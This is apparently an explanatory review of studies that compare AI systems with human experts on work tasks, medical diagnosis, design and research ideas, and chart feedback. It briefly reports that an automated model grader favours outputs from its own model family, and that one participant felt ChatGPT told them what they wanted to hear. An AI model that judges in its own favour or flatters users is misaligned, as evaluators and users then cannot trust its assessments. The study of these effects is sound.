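| Catastrophic if someone had used it | about 3% |
| Better than the expert's after all | 23% |

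"Catastrophic" covered errors such as giving a wrong diagnosis, insulting a customer or recommending fraud. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, a little under 2% of all its work was catastrophic. That rate is high for work that goes straight to a patient, though low for a draft that an expert will check.

The team re-examined only GPT-5's losses. A second grader would presumably have turned some of its wins into losses as well, so the last row doesn't mean that GPT-5's win rate should be 23% higher among these cases.

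#### File formats

Claude had the best results for every kind of file, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5 did best when the answer was plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude has better visual sense, but note that the text tasks also come from different occupations than the file tasks.

The models also had different tools. The team ran Claude through Anthropic's website to use a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a program for running code. Part of Claude's lead on slides and spreadsheets may therefore come from the feature rather than the model.

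Many of GPT-5's formatting errors were also easy to fix. More than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. The team wrote a general prompt that told it, among other things, to avoid a special hyphen that some computers display badly, to turn every page into an image and to check for cut-off or overlapping text. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

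That is a fairly large gain from a prompt that gave GPT-5 no knowledge of law or nursing. A score on *GDPval* measures the whole product as a client would see it, so a model that reasons soundly can lose because a slide looks bad. The gain also means that the first scores understate what the same models could do for someone who knew how to prompt them.

#### Agreement between graders

The team measured agreement by turning each verdict into a number *H*, which is 1 if the model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert wins. The agreement between two graders on the same piece of work is:

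*A* = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A pair of verdicts scores 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if one is a win and the other a tie, and 0 if they are opposite. Agreement between human experts averaged 70.8% over the graded work.

That figure compares with the 50% agreement expected from two graders who tossed coins, so the experts did clearly better than chance but were far from unanimous. Chance agreement is higher when one side wins most of the comparisons. If two graders each picked GPT-4o at random in 12.5% of cases and never called a tie, they would agree in 1 − 2 × 0.125 × 0.875, or about 78%, of cases. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell apart from an expert's, but higher chance agreement explains some of it.

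The automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than a second expert did. Agreement was lower when the grader judged the stronger OpenAI models. The team links this to self-preference, a model grader's tendency to favour outputs from itself or its own model family.

The grader also had no internet access, could run only one programming language, lacked some fonts and processed sounds other than speech poorly. The team left out 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons, so the grader's agreement figure applies only to the other 208.

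OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released much stronger models since these tests, so the first scores mainly describe the models of 2025. Whether a newer score can be compared with them depends on who graded it. Epoch AI takes its scores from a public leaderboard and describes them as human experts' judgments. A score from the automated grader is a different measurement, especially for OpenAI's models.

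#### What a win rate is worth

A model that loses most of its comparisons can still save time, if checking its work is quick enough. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time the expert would need alone (not a verdict, as above). On the graded tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

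| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody checks | Speed-up with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but this procedure made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the expert was slower. The procedure breaks even when the time spent on review equals the time saved by the model's successes, which happens at a win rate of about 109 / 404, or 27%.

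The formula assumes that the expert starts again whenever the model's version is worse, which understates the model's usefulness, because other experts considered about half of GPT-5's losing versions usable. In other ways it overstates that usefulness, because it assumes the expert always spots bad work and leaves out the harm from rare catastrophic mistakes that slip through.

### What the tasks leave out of a job

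Even a model that won every comparison on *GDPval* might be unable to do any of the 44 jobs. The tasks involve no physical work, contact with colleagues or clients, proprietary software or personal data. The model gets full instructions at the start and one attempt at each task. Graders considered 89% of the graded tasks well specified. Office workers first have to find out what the boss wants, which spreadsheet is current and whether the deadline is firm.

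Patwardhan and colleagues accept this. They call the collection a limited first cut of knowledge work and plan versions with more interaction. They also tested part of the objection by shortening the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter requests left out details such as where to find a number in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

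This supports the objection, but the test was uneven because GPT-5 worked from the shortened requests and the paper describes no new human work done from them. A professional given the same vague request might also have guessed wrong, or might have phoned the client, which the model could not do. The test can't distinguish poor judgement about context from the lack of any way to ask.

Allowing only one attempt also puts the model at a disadvantage. In practice, a user who gets a spreadsheet with a missing column will say so and get a new version a few minutes later. The paper makes this point about its time estimates, which assume that a second attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

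Task length may be a bigger problem than vagueness. Models had their highest win rates on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and the rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Since most jobs consist of projects that go on for weeks, the average over 220 mostly shorter tasks probably overstated how well the models of 2025 could replace a worker. It is a much better guide to how they would have done on well-briefed work that someone else would check.

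### Diagnosis against a known answer

Finding out what to ask is a large part of medical work. Microsoft built a test around this, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. Each case starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The AI system or physician then asks questions and orders tests, one step at a time, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

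A program called the gatekeeper holds the full case record and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the diagnostician orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because a missing result would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second program, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the known one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. Both programs are language models with fixed instructions. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would have cost, so ordering every test counts against a system.

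Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, adds a layer to an existing language model. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes this layer as an "orchestrator" that simulates a panel of clinical experts. The panel chooses the next question or test and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

The first set of cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of puzzling patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

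#### What the physicians could use

Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the 304 journal cases right, according to *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report. Textbooks and internet searches therefore raised physicians' score by 14 percentage points and cut the AI system's lead from 61 points to 47.

An earlier version of the study, which Microsoft released in 2025, had only the harder condition. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 American and British generalists worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly, against 85% for MAI-DxO. From that comparison, Microsoft could describe its system as four times as good as experienced doctors, but the ratio is 2.3 when doctors can use reference materials.

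Work commissioned for a study is not automatically a fair baseline. The 2025 physicians may have tried as hard as they could, but they did not have the books and colleagues that a doctor would consult about a baffling patient. The 2026 version is better in this respect, and a wide gap remains.

The comparison is still limited because the physicians were generalists. The Korean report cites an objection by the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. It is odd to compare a simulated panel of experts with a single generalist, although no specialist covers every field in the journal's series and most patients see a generalist first. The result is good evidence that the system's knowledge covers more rare diseases than a general physician can remember or look up, but it doesn't show how the system compares with the team that would take over the case.

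MAI-DxO may also have memorised the journal cases, since they are published. Memorisation is less likely to be the full explanation for its results, because it did almost as well on the emergency cases, which come from hospital records that researchers can get only after a credentialing process. The results on the emergency cases are also more useful for everyday medicine, because the journal picks unusual cases, and a system that is good at diagnosing exotic diseases might overlook a common one.

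#### How this differs from preference

In the ear, nose and throat study and in *GDPval*, experts judge which answer is better. Microsoft's test scores answers against the patient's diagnosis, so a persuasive answer that names the wrong disease gets no credit. The judge still has to decide whether a nearly correct diagnosis deserves a 3 or a 4, but that takes much less judgement than deciding whether an answer is good.

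The drawback is that the score measures only whether the diagnosis is correct. Two doctors might reach the same diagnosis, one after ruling out the conditions that could kill the patient overnight and the other by a lucky guess. They would get the same score, although any experienced colleague would prefer the first. The score also leaves out how well the doctor explained the diagnosis and what treatment followed. A preference study can capture all of this if the graders notice it.

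Even among tests with a known answer, the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) summarises another 2026 study, in which researchers gave an OpenAI model the medical profiles and histories of emergency patients. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Its lead was 12 points, compared with the 33 Microsoft found on its emergency cases. The model, the cases and the scoring all differed, and in the OpenAI model's study the researchers supplied the information, so nobody had to decide what to ask.

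Microsoft's cases are still simulations, with a program in place of the patient. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or get worse while the tests are running. Microsoft has begun a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system on real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

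## Blind grading of designs and research ideas

Researchers can check a diagnosis against the disease the patient turned out to have, but a design for a travel exercise device has no correct answer. Studies of designs and ideas therefore usually ask graders to score several qualities, most often novelty (how much the idea differs from what exists), usefulness (how well it meets the need) and feasibility (whether anyone could build it or carry it out).

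Novelty often conflicts with feasibility and usefulness. A familiar idea is usually feasible because someone has already made it, and it is easy to be original if the thing doesn't have to work. Averaging the scores hides this conflict. In *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* (2023), Ma, McComb and colleagues had experts score concepts from 0 to 2 on each quality. One concept from the language model GPT-3, a bird-cage-style powder dispenser with a motorised rotor, scored 2 for novelty and 1 for both feasibility and usefulness. Another, a handheld weighted bar for exercise that is more or less a dumbbell, scored 0 for novelty and 2 for the other two. Both concepts average 1.33.

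Averages are even less helpful when a high score is good on some scales and bad on others. In *How Generative AI Supports Human in Conceptual Design* (2025), Chen, Song and colleagues asked 20 novice designers to design a baby chair and a set of musical toy bricks, and let some of them use ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. Five professional designers then rated the results in random order, though the researchers don't state whether these raters knew who had used AI. High scores were good for novelty, feasibility, usability and range of functions, but a high cost score meant the product was expensive.

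### GPT-3 against crowd workers

Ma and colleagues took their design problems and human answers from an earlier study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for 100 solutions to each problem. Two specialists in design theory graded 600 solutions to three of the problems: an exercise device for travel, a new way to measure time, and a device that spreads a light coating of powder.

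On all three problems, GPT-3's concepts scored significantly higher for feasibility and usefulness, and the crowd workers' concepts scored significantly higher for novelty.

The crowd workers were not trained designers, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3's concepts were more useful than a designer's would have been. Some workers didn't answer the question. One responded to the problem about measuring time with a plan to use a zip line to keep a dog in a yard. The graders gave this 0 for usefulness but 2 for novelty. A few answers like that would raise the crowd's average novelty score and lower its average usefulness score.

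GPT-3 had a different handicap, because it had to produce 100 ideas in one go and after a while began to repeat itself with small changes. The graders judged novelty partly against the other ideas in the same set, so this repetition lowered GPT-3's scores. The crowd's ideas came from many people with different backgrounds, who were less likely to repeat each other.

GPT-3's concepts were also shorter and less detailed than the workers', so length can't explain their higher scores for usefulness. The two graders agreed only modestly, and the paper doesn't state whether they knew the source of each concept. The published examples of GPT-3's concepts still have their list numbers, such as "14.", which would have revealed their source if the graders saw the numbers.

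### Designers and other professionals as the baseline

In *Diamond of Thought* (2024), Miao, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human designers on four briefs for wearable devices, including a health monitor for nursing homes and a remote control for construction machinery. They tested GPT-4 in three set-ups, the simplest of which gave it only the brief. In another, the prompt also led it through the stages of a design. The most elaborate, called Diamond of Thought, took GPT-4 through repeated rounds of producing and merging ideas, and supplied examples from a database of 2,732 existing prototypes and products.

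Six professional designers with more than five years' experience graded the results. The human designers' work scored higher for novelty than the best GPT-4 set-up's, but lower for rationality (how sensible and practical the design was) and completeness. All three differences were statistically significant, but the total scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.89).

The team asked the graders to guess whether a person had made each design, so the designs presumably had no labels, though the paper doesn't describe the grading as blind. The graders attributed 71% of the human designs and 63% of the designs from the best GPT-4 set-up to a person. If each grader guessed once per brief, those percentages are 17 and 15 guesses out of 24.

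The human designers worked from their own knowledge, while GPT-4 in its best set-up could draw on thousands of past cases. The early version of Microsoft's diagnosis study had a similar imbalance, because the doctors had no reference books. GPT-4 did much worse without the extra help, and one grader complained that a proposal from the simplest set-up was "merely reiterating the design requirements". The result therefore compares designers with a particular way of using GPT-4.

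Other comparisons differ on novelty. In *Comparing the Ideation Quality of Humans With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bilgram, Hahn and colleagues collected product ideas from human professionals and an AI system and had the ideas graded blind. The AI's ideas scored significantly higher for novelty and customer benefit and about the same for feasibility. But according to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), the novelty scores came from a single expert, so they may largely reflect one person's taste.

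Terwiesch and colleagues had potential customers grade product ideas from MBA students and GPT-4. The students had proposed products costing $50 or less for college students, in an American course in 2021, before chatbots were common. The team drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 produce another 200, half of them with six successful past ideas in the prompt. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's without examples and 49.3% with them. A separate blinded panel rated the students' ideas slightly more novel, at 40.6% compared with 36% to 37% for GPT-4's.

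Polished wording can't explain much of GPT-4's lead. The researchers had the model rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and showed both versions to new raters, none of whom saw the same idea twice. Rewriting raised purchase intent by only about one percentage point, which was not significant. The researchers note, however, that MBA students may already be unusually good at pitching.

Terwiesch and colleagues also argue that a company looking for a product cares less about its average idea than its best one, because it can discard the bad ones. GPT-4 did well by that measure too, with 35 of the top 40 ideas. But its ideas were more alike than the students', a weakness that a grader scoring one idea at a time is unlikely to notice.

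The way a design is presented can also affect its grades. In *Creativity Rivalry* (2025), Vo entered a competition to design a light fixture for a children's waiting room, once with a freelance designer and once with a set of AI tools, and had 120 crowd workers grade the results blind. The AI design scored significantly higher for style when shown as a three-dimensional rendering, but not when people explored the finished model in a virtual room. The study used only one designer, who had no expertise in lighting, so it can't show how designers in general compare with AI.

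| Study | Source of human ideas | Graders of novelty | Source hidden? | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Crowd workers | Two design specialists | Not stated | People |
| Miao and colleagues | Designers | Six professional designers | Apparently | People |
| Bilgram and colleagues | Professionals | One expert | Yes | AI |
| Terwiesch and colleagues | MBA students | Potential customers | Yes | People |
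| Vo | One freelance designer | Crowd workers | Yes | No significant difference |

*Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, a meta-analysis of 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025, found a small advantage for AI that was not statistically significant. AI's apparent advantage in originality depended on a few studies with very large effects. More elaborate set-ups may do better. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), trained evaluators scored pairs of AI systems higher for creativity and novelty than pairs of people.

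The result can depend on which people the AI is compared with. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), raters scored images by visual artists highest for creativity. Images by non-artists came next, about level with AI images based on human ideas, and images that the AI made without such guidance came last. A study could therefore have reported that AI matches people or that it falls well short of them, depending on whether it used only the non-artists or only the artists.

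### Current models

Some studies from 2026 test much newer models but address different questions. In *BrickBench* (2026), AI agents design LEGO-style models from a written request. Five people who knew LEGO design saw an agent's build next to a person's build with a matching number of parts and tried to pick the person's. They were right in 323 of 360 cases (90%). They mistook GPT-6 Astra's work for a person's more often than any other agent's, but in only 4 of 21 pairs. The agents' builds met the request well but lacked the proportions and surface detail of human designs. The result doesn't show which builds the raters preferred, because their task was to recognise the human one.

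*Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) measures preference. Twelve professional designers made 1,019 blind pairwise comparisons on 185 tasks, choosing the set of designs they would hand to the client. In comparisons between the Design Anything system and its closest rival, JarvisHub, they preferred Design Anything 51% of the time and JarvisHub 37%, and called a tie in the other 12%. These results rank the two systems, but they don't show whether either is as good as a designer, because AI systems made all the designs.

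To compare current models with professional designers, researchers would have to combine these approaches. They would give both the same briefs, then show the unlabeled results to other designers and ask which one they would send to the client.

### Research ideas from experts and from a model

Reviewers of research proposals have to imagine the results of experiments that nobody has run. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, with proposals from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about prompting, or how to word requests to language models, because such projects are fairly cheap to carry out.

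The researchers each chose one of seven topics, such as mathematics or factual accuracy, and the system supplied an idea on the same topic. They had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and the team removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. The system then ranked these and submitted the best.

This selection probably favoured the model. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the ideas the model ranked highest with fairly ordinary ideas from experts.

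To keep presentation from influencing the scores, all proposals followed a template with fields for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, example test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the first author checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two sources apart were right only half the time. The model's proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the researchers'.

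Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals blind. Some had also written a proposal, but nobody reviewed their own. They scored each quality from 1 to 10. The table's last column covers a third set of proposals, which the first author picked by hand from the model's output.

| Quality | Researchers | Model | Model, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
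| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The difference in feasibility was small enough to be due to chance.

Feasibility also correlated at only 0.10 with the overall score, compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement. Reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether anyone could carry out the project.

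The reviewers' comments suggest that this mattered. They criticised the model's ideas for vague methods, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions. One proposal called for further training of a model with 176 billion parameters, which takes a lot of expensive hardware. The researchers' ideas tended to be more practical and less original. One reviewer wrote of such an idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

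Replacing these reviewers with language models would be risky. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that small changes to the prompt can reverse a model's judgment of novelty on more than half of the pairs it grades.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

The team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang) then tested how some of these ideas worked in practice in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from within their preferred topics. Nineteen got an idea from a researcher and 24 got one from the model, without being told which. All 43 had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

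The table shows the average scores for the same ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| Quality | Researchers' ideas | Change | Model's ideas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

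Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures, and the model's ideas lost their lead. They ended up scoring lower than the researchers' ideas, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not significant. When the team counted all 181 reviews separately, the differences were significant for every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent. It therefore remains uncertain whether the model's ideas turned out worse.

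Luck in the first round may explain part of the fall. The model's ideas in the follow-up had first averaged 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all the model's ideas in the original study. The researchers' ideas had first averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10. If those differences were only noise, new reviewers would, on average, score the model's ideas about 0.52 lower and the researchers' about 0.27 higher, even if nothing else had changed. Together, these shifts would account for 0.79 of the 1.83-point difference between the two changes in effectiveness, leaving more than a point unexplained. For novelty, the same calculation accounts for only about 0.1 of the 1.04 points.

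Poor execution is a less likely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. The people working on the model's ideas spent less time on them (94 hours compared with 113), but said they were slightly more familiar with the topic.

Some projects lost the part that had impressed reviewers. One of the model's proposals called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a language model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas had a change like this, and none of the researchers' did. The gap was still significant when Si and colleagues left those six out.

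The reviewers' comments suggest a more general explanation. People who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and marked down one of the model's ideas, for instance, because it was hardly better than prompting a model to be empathetic. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

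A score for a proposal is therefore partly a guess about results. In this study, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the model's ideas, those that reviewers found most exciting as proposals even tended to be less exciting as finished projects.

It is less clear why reviewers overrated the model's ideas but not the researchers'. Perhaps researchers usually think about whether an experiment could work before proposing it, and reviewers assume the same of any proposal that looks equally professional. The shared template and style were necessary for a fair blind comparison, but they may have hidden signs that an idea was poorly thought through.

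The drop may differ in size for other kinds of ideas and for newer models. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier evidence that average purchase intent among target customers is the best early indicator of a product's later value. People may therefore be better at judging cheap consumer products from descriptions than at judging research methods. Si and colleagues also suggest feeding experimental results back into the process that generates ideas. A model that could test its ideas first might discard the ones that only sound good.

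## Feedback from experts and from ChatGPT on a person's own work

Unlike reviewers of other people's ideas, people who ask for comments on their own chart, essay or proof have to decide what to change. Preference for human experts has been clearest among them, but it is hard to interpret because the expert and the model usually differ in many ways.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *How Good is ChatGPT in Giving Advice on Your Visualization Design?*, compared ChatGPT with people in two ways. The researchers scored ChatGPT's written answers to forum questions higher than people's, but practitioners who took their own charts to both ChatGPT and professors strongly preferred the professors.

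### Answers to forum questions

The questions came from VisGuides, a forum where people ask about charts, maps and other data visualizations. Kim and colleagues used 119 of its 226 questions, leaving out those that were too vague, had no reply or did not describe the graphic well enough. Eighty-six of the questions they used asked for comments on the asker's own graphic, and the other 33 asked about general design guidelines.

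The team told ChatGPT to act as a visualization expert and gave it each question, using GPT-3.5 in May 2023 and GPT-4 a year later. GPT-3.5 could only read text, while GPT-4 also received the image. The table shows the average scores, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (answers everything the poster asked) | 4.92 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
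| Topicality (stays on the subject) | 4.87 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| Breadth (range of ideas) | 4.62 | 4.45 | 3.35 |
| Depth (explanation and insight) | 3.44 | 4.43 | 3.52 |
| Clarity | 4.93 | 4.97 | 4.30 |
| Actionability (gives advice the poster can carry out) | 3.99 | 4.92 | 3.85 |

GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people on all six qualities. GPT-3.5 scored significantly higher on four and about the same as people on depth and actionability. Many of its suggestions, such as adding labels and a legend, would apply to almost any chart. The best human replies were more specific. For example, one person told the poster to put "Estimated Production" in front of a bare number. Other people did little more than approve the design.

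Two members of the research team scored a fifth of the questions together to agree on what each score meant, and one of them scored the rest. The paper describes no blinding. A spreadsheet held ChatGPT's answers and the people's replies for each question, and even with blinding, ChatGPT's neat lists would probably have shown which answers were its own. Most of the scores are therefore the opinion of one person who very likely knew the source of each answer.

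The team also did not score accuracy, which they considered less suitable for design questions, and this may have hidden a weakness. Thirty-two of the questions were about colours, but people rarely named the colours they had used, and GPT-3.5 could not see them. It still scored no differently on these questions than on the others. Advice about colours ought to be worse from someone who hasn't seen them, so the six scores probably did not capture how well the advice fitted the chart.

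People had one advantage in the scoring because the team gave all their replies to a question a single joint score. Breadth averaged 4.06 when several people had replied, compared with 3.06 when only one had. A typical forum user was therefore further behind ChatGPT than the table suggests.

People also did much better on questions about general guidelines than on requests for feedback on someone's own graphic. Their answers scored 4.24 for depth on guidelines and 3.24 on feedback, while GPT-4's scored 4.64 and 4.35, so its lead was about 0.4 points on guidelines and 1.1 on feedback. A volunteer has to work out what a stranger's data mean and what the chart is for before commenting usefully, and many may not have had the time. The brief replies on Reddit's medical forum were easy to outscore for a similar reason.

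### The same answers, judged by 210 people online

Two members of the team later recruited 210 outside judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for *Understanding Why ChatGPT Outperforms Humans in Visualization Design Advice* (Ahn and Kim, 2025). The judges saw a forum question with one answer from ChatGPT and one from people, and marked on a five-point scale which was better on each of the six qualities and overall. The sample contained 35 of the 119 questions, and three judges compared each pair of answers.

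On average, the participants favoured both versions of ChatGPT on every quality, with the widest margins for coverage, breadth and overall quality. Their ratings make it less likely that the original scores only reflected one researcher's taste. But the paper does not state whether the participants knew which answer came from ChatGPT, or whether they had any experience of making charts. They were also judging advice about someone else's work.

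The participants and the researchers seem to have meant different things by depth. The researchers rated GPT-4 almost a full point higher than GPT-3.5 for depth, while the participants rated GPT-3.5 higher. GPT-3.5's answers averaged 463 words to GPT-4's 255, and participants praised their detail, but they still rated GPT-4 higher overall.

Ahn and Kim then used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with its overall rating. Coverage and topicality were the strongest predictors. Participants also tended to prefer answers that gave examples or analogies, and answers that gave advice on what the chart should help readers do, such as compare groups. The amount of text was not a significant predictor, and Ahn and Kim conclude that people do not simply reward long answers.

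That conclusion is plausible, but the regression is weak evidence for it. The same participant rated coverage and overall quality in one sitting, so someone who liked an answer may have rated it higher on both. Longer answers also tend to cover more. If length raises the coverage rating, and the model already includes coverage, length may add little to the model's predictions even though it affected the overall rating.

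### Practitioners with their own charts

For the live sessions, Kim and colleagues recruited 12 people who make visualizations, including a journalist, a developer, two scientists and two students. In July and August 2023, each brought a graphic and some questions to a video call and discussed them with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and with one or two professors of visualization. Half started with ChatGPT and half with the professors.

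GPT-3.5 could not see the graphic, so the participants entered the chart type, a description, and how it represented the data. The professors looked at the graphic on a shared screen. Participants could ask follow-up questions in both sessions. After each session, they rated statements about the advice on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The paper reports the results as a statistic called *U*. Pairing each of the 12 ratings of the experts with each of the 12 ratings of ChatGPT gives 144 pairs. *U* is the number of pairs in which the rating of the experts is higher, plus half the number of ties. Dividing *U* by 144 gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the experts is higher than a randomly chosen rating of ChatGPT, with ties counted as half.

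| Measure | *U* | *U* / 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 128.5 | 89% |
| Satisfying to interact with | 113.5 | 79% |
| Accurate | 113.5 | 79% |
| Helpful | 110.0 | 76% |
| Adaptable to the person's preferences | 105.5 | 73% |

If the participants had rated both sources alike, every figure in the last column would be about 50%. They also rated the professors significantly higher for understanding the context, knowing the subject and making actionable recommendations. The two sources did not differ significantly in how clear and concise their explanations were, or in how much participants worried about bias or misleading information. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

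In interviews, participants said the professors' advice was about the chart in front of them. One said ChatGPT's advice was more like "being tossed a list of potential tools". Another said the professor suggested improvements without redesigning the whole chart, while ChatGPT tended to propose radical changes.

The participants also valued talking with the professors. They could clear up a misunderstanding without phrasing a precise question, and the professors would stop to ask what part of a graphic meant. These conversations often brought up problems that the participants had not asked about. One participant complained that with ChatGPT, "if you cannot think of the question, it will not give you the answer". Another felt that ChatGPT told them what they wanted to hear.

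ChatGPT was more popular as a source of ideas. One participant asked it for 20, dismissed 16 as nonsense, and thought the other four might never have come up otherwise. The same participant warned that it would be easy to be fooled in an unfamiliar field.

### What the sessions can and cannot isolate

The live sessions differed from the forum comparison in many other ways, so the results don't establish that people like ChatGPT's advice less when they know it comes from a machine.

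| | Forum answers | Live sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Could the model see the graphic? | Only GPT-4 | No |
| Human advisers | Anonymous forum users | Professors of visualization |
| Form of the human advice | Written replies | Spoken conversation |
| Judges | Researchers | People who had made the graphics |
| Did the judges know the source? | Very likely | Yes |

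The live sessions cannot show that people prefer advice simply because it comes from a person. The professors had seen the graphic, and they gave different advice from ChatGPT, in a different way.

Comparing results for the same model removes some of the apparent contradiction. On the forum, GPT-3.5 did no better than people on depth, and the practitioners also complained about a lack of depth. GPT-4 clearly beat the forum users on depth, but nobody in the live sessions used it. GPT-4 may have improved because it was a stronger model, because it could see the images, or both.

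Some of the professors' higher ratings for reliability may also reflect their title rather than their advice. When asked about trust, one participant pointed out that the human adviser was "a professor in visualization", which is a reasonable basis for trusting the adviser more than an unfamiliar chatbot. Experiments that change only the label on an answer can measure the effect of the title separately.

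A cleaner comparison would put the professors and a model that can see images behind the same chat window, and tell only half the practitioners which was which. If the professors won only among those who were told, their identity would explain the result, but if they won in both groups, the explanation would be the advice or the conversation.

### How the professors ran the conversation

The transcripts show some of what the practitioners were responding to. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (Ahn, Bach and colleagues, 2026) counted what each adviser did in the 24 conversations. One researcher coded all the conversations and a second independently coded half, with good agreement.

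| What the adviser did | Professors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a ready-made solution | 23 | 73 |
| Gave a hint, principle or resource to help the person work it out | 32 | 0 |
| Critiqued the current design | 9 | 5 |
| Acknowledged that the problem was difficult | 23 | 2 |

ChatGPT offered three times as many solutions as the professors and never gave a hint. The professors usually helped people explain what their graphic was for before discussing how to change it.

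Ahn and colleagues wrote instructions that made a chatbot, DesignMentor, behave in a similar way. It asks about the goal and the audience, describes the graphic, diagnoses problems and gives hints before it proposes a solution. In a new experiment, 24 practitioners discussed their own graphics for ten minutes each with DesignMentor and with ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers called the chatbots "Version A" and "Version B" and varied their order.

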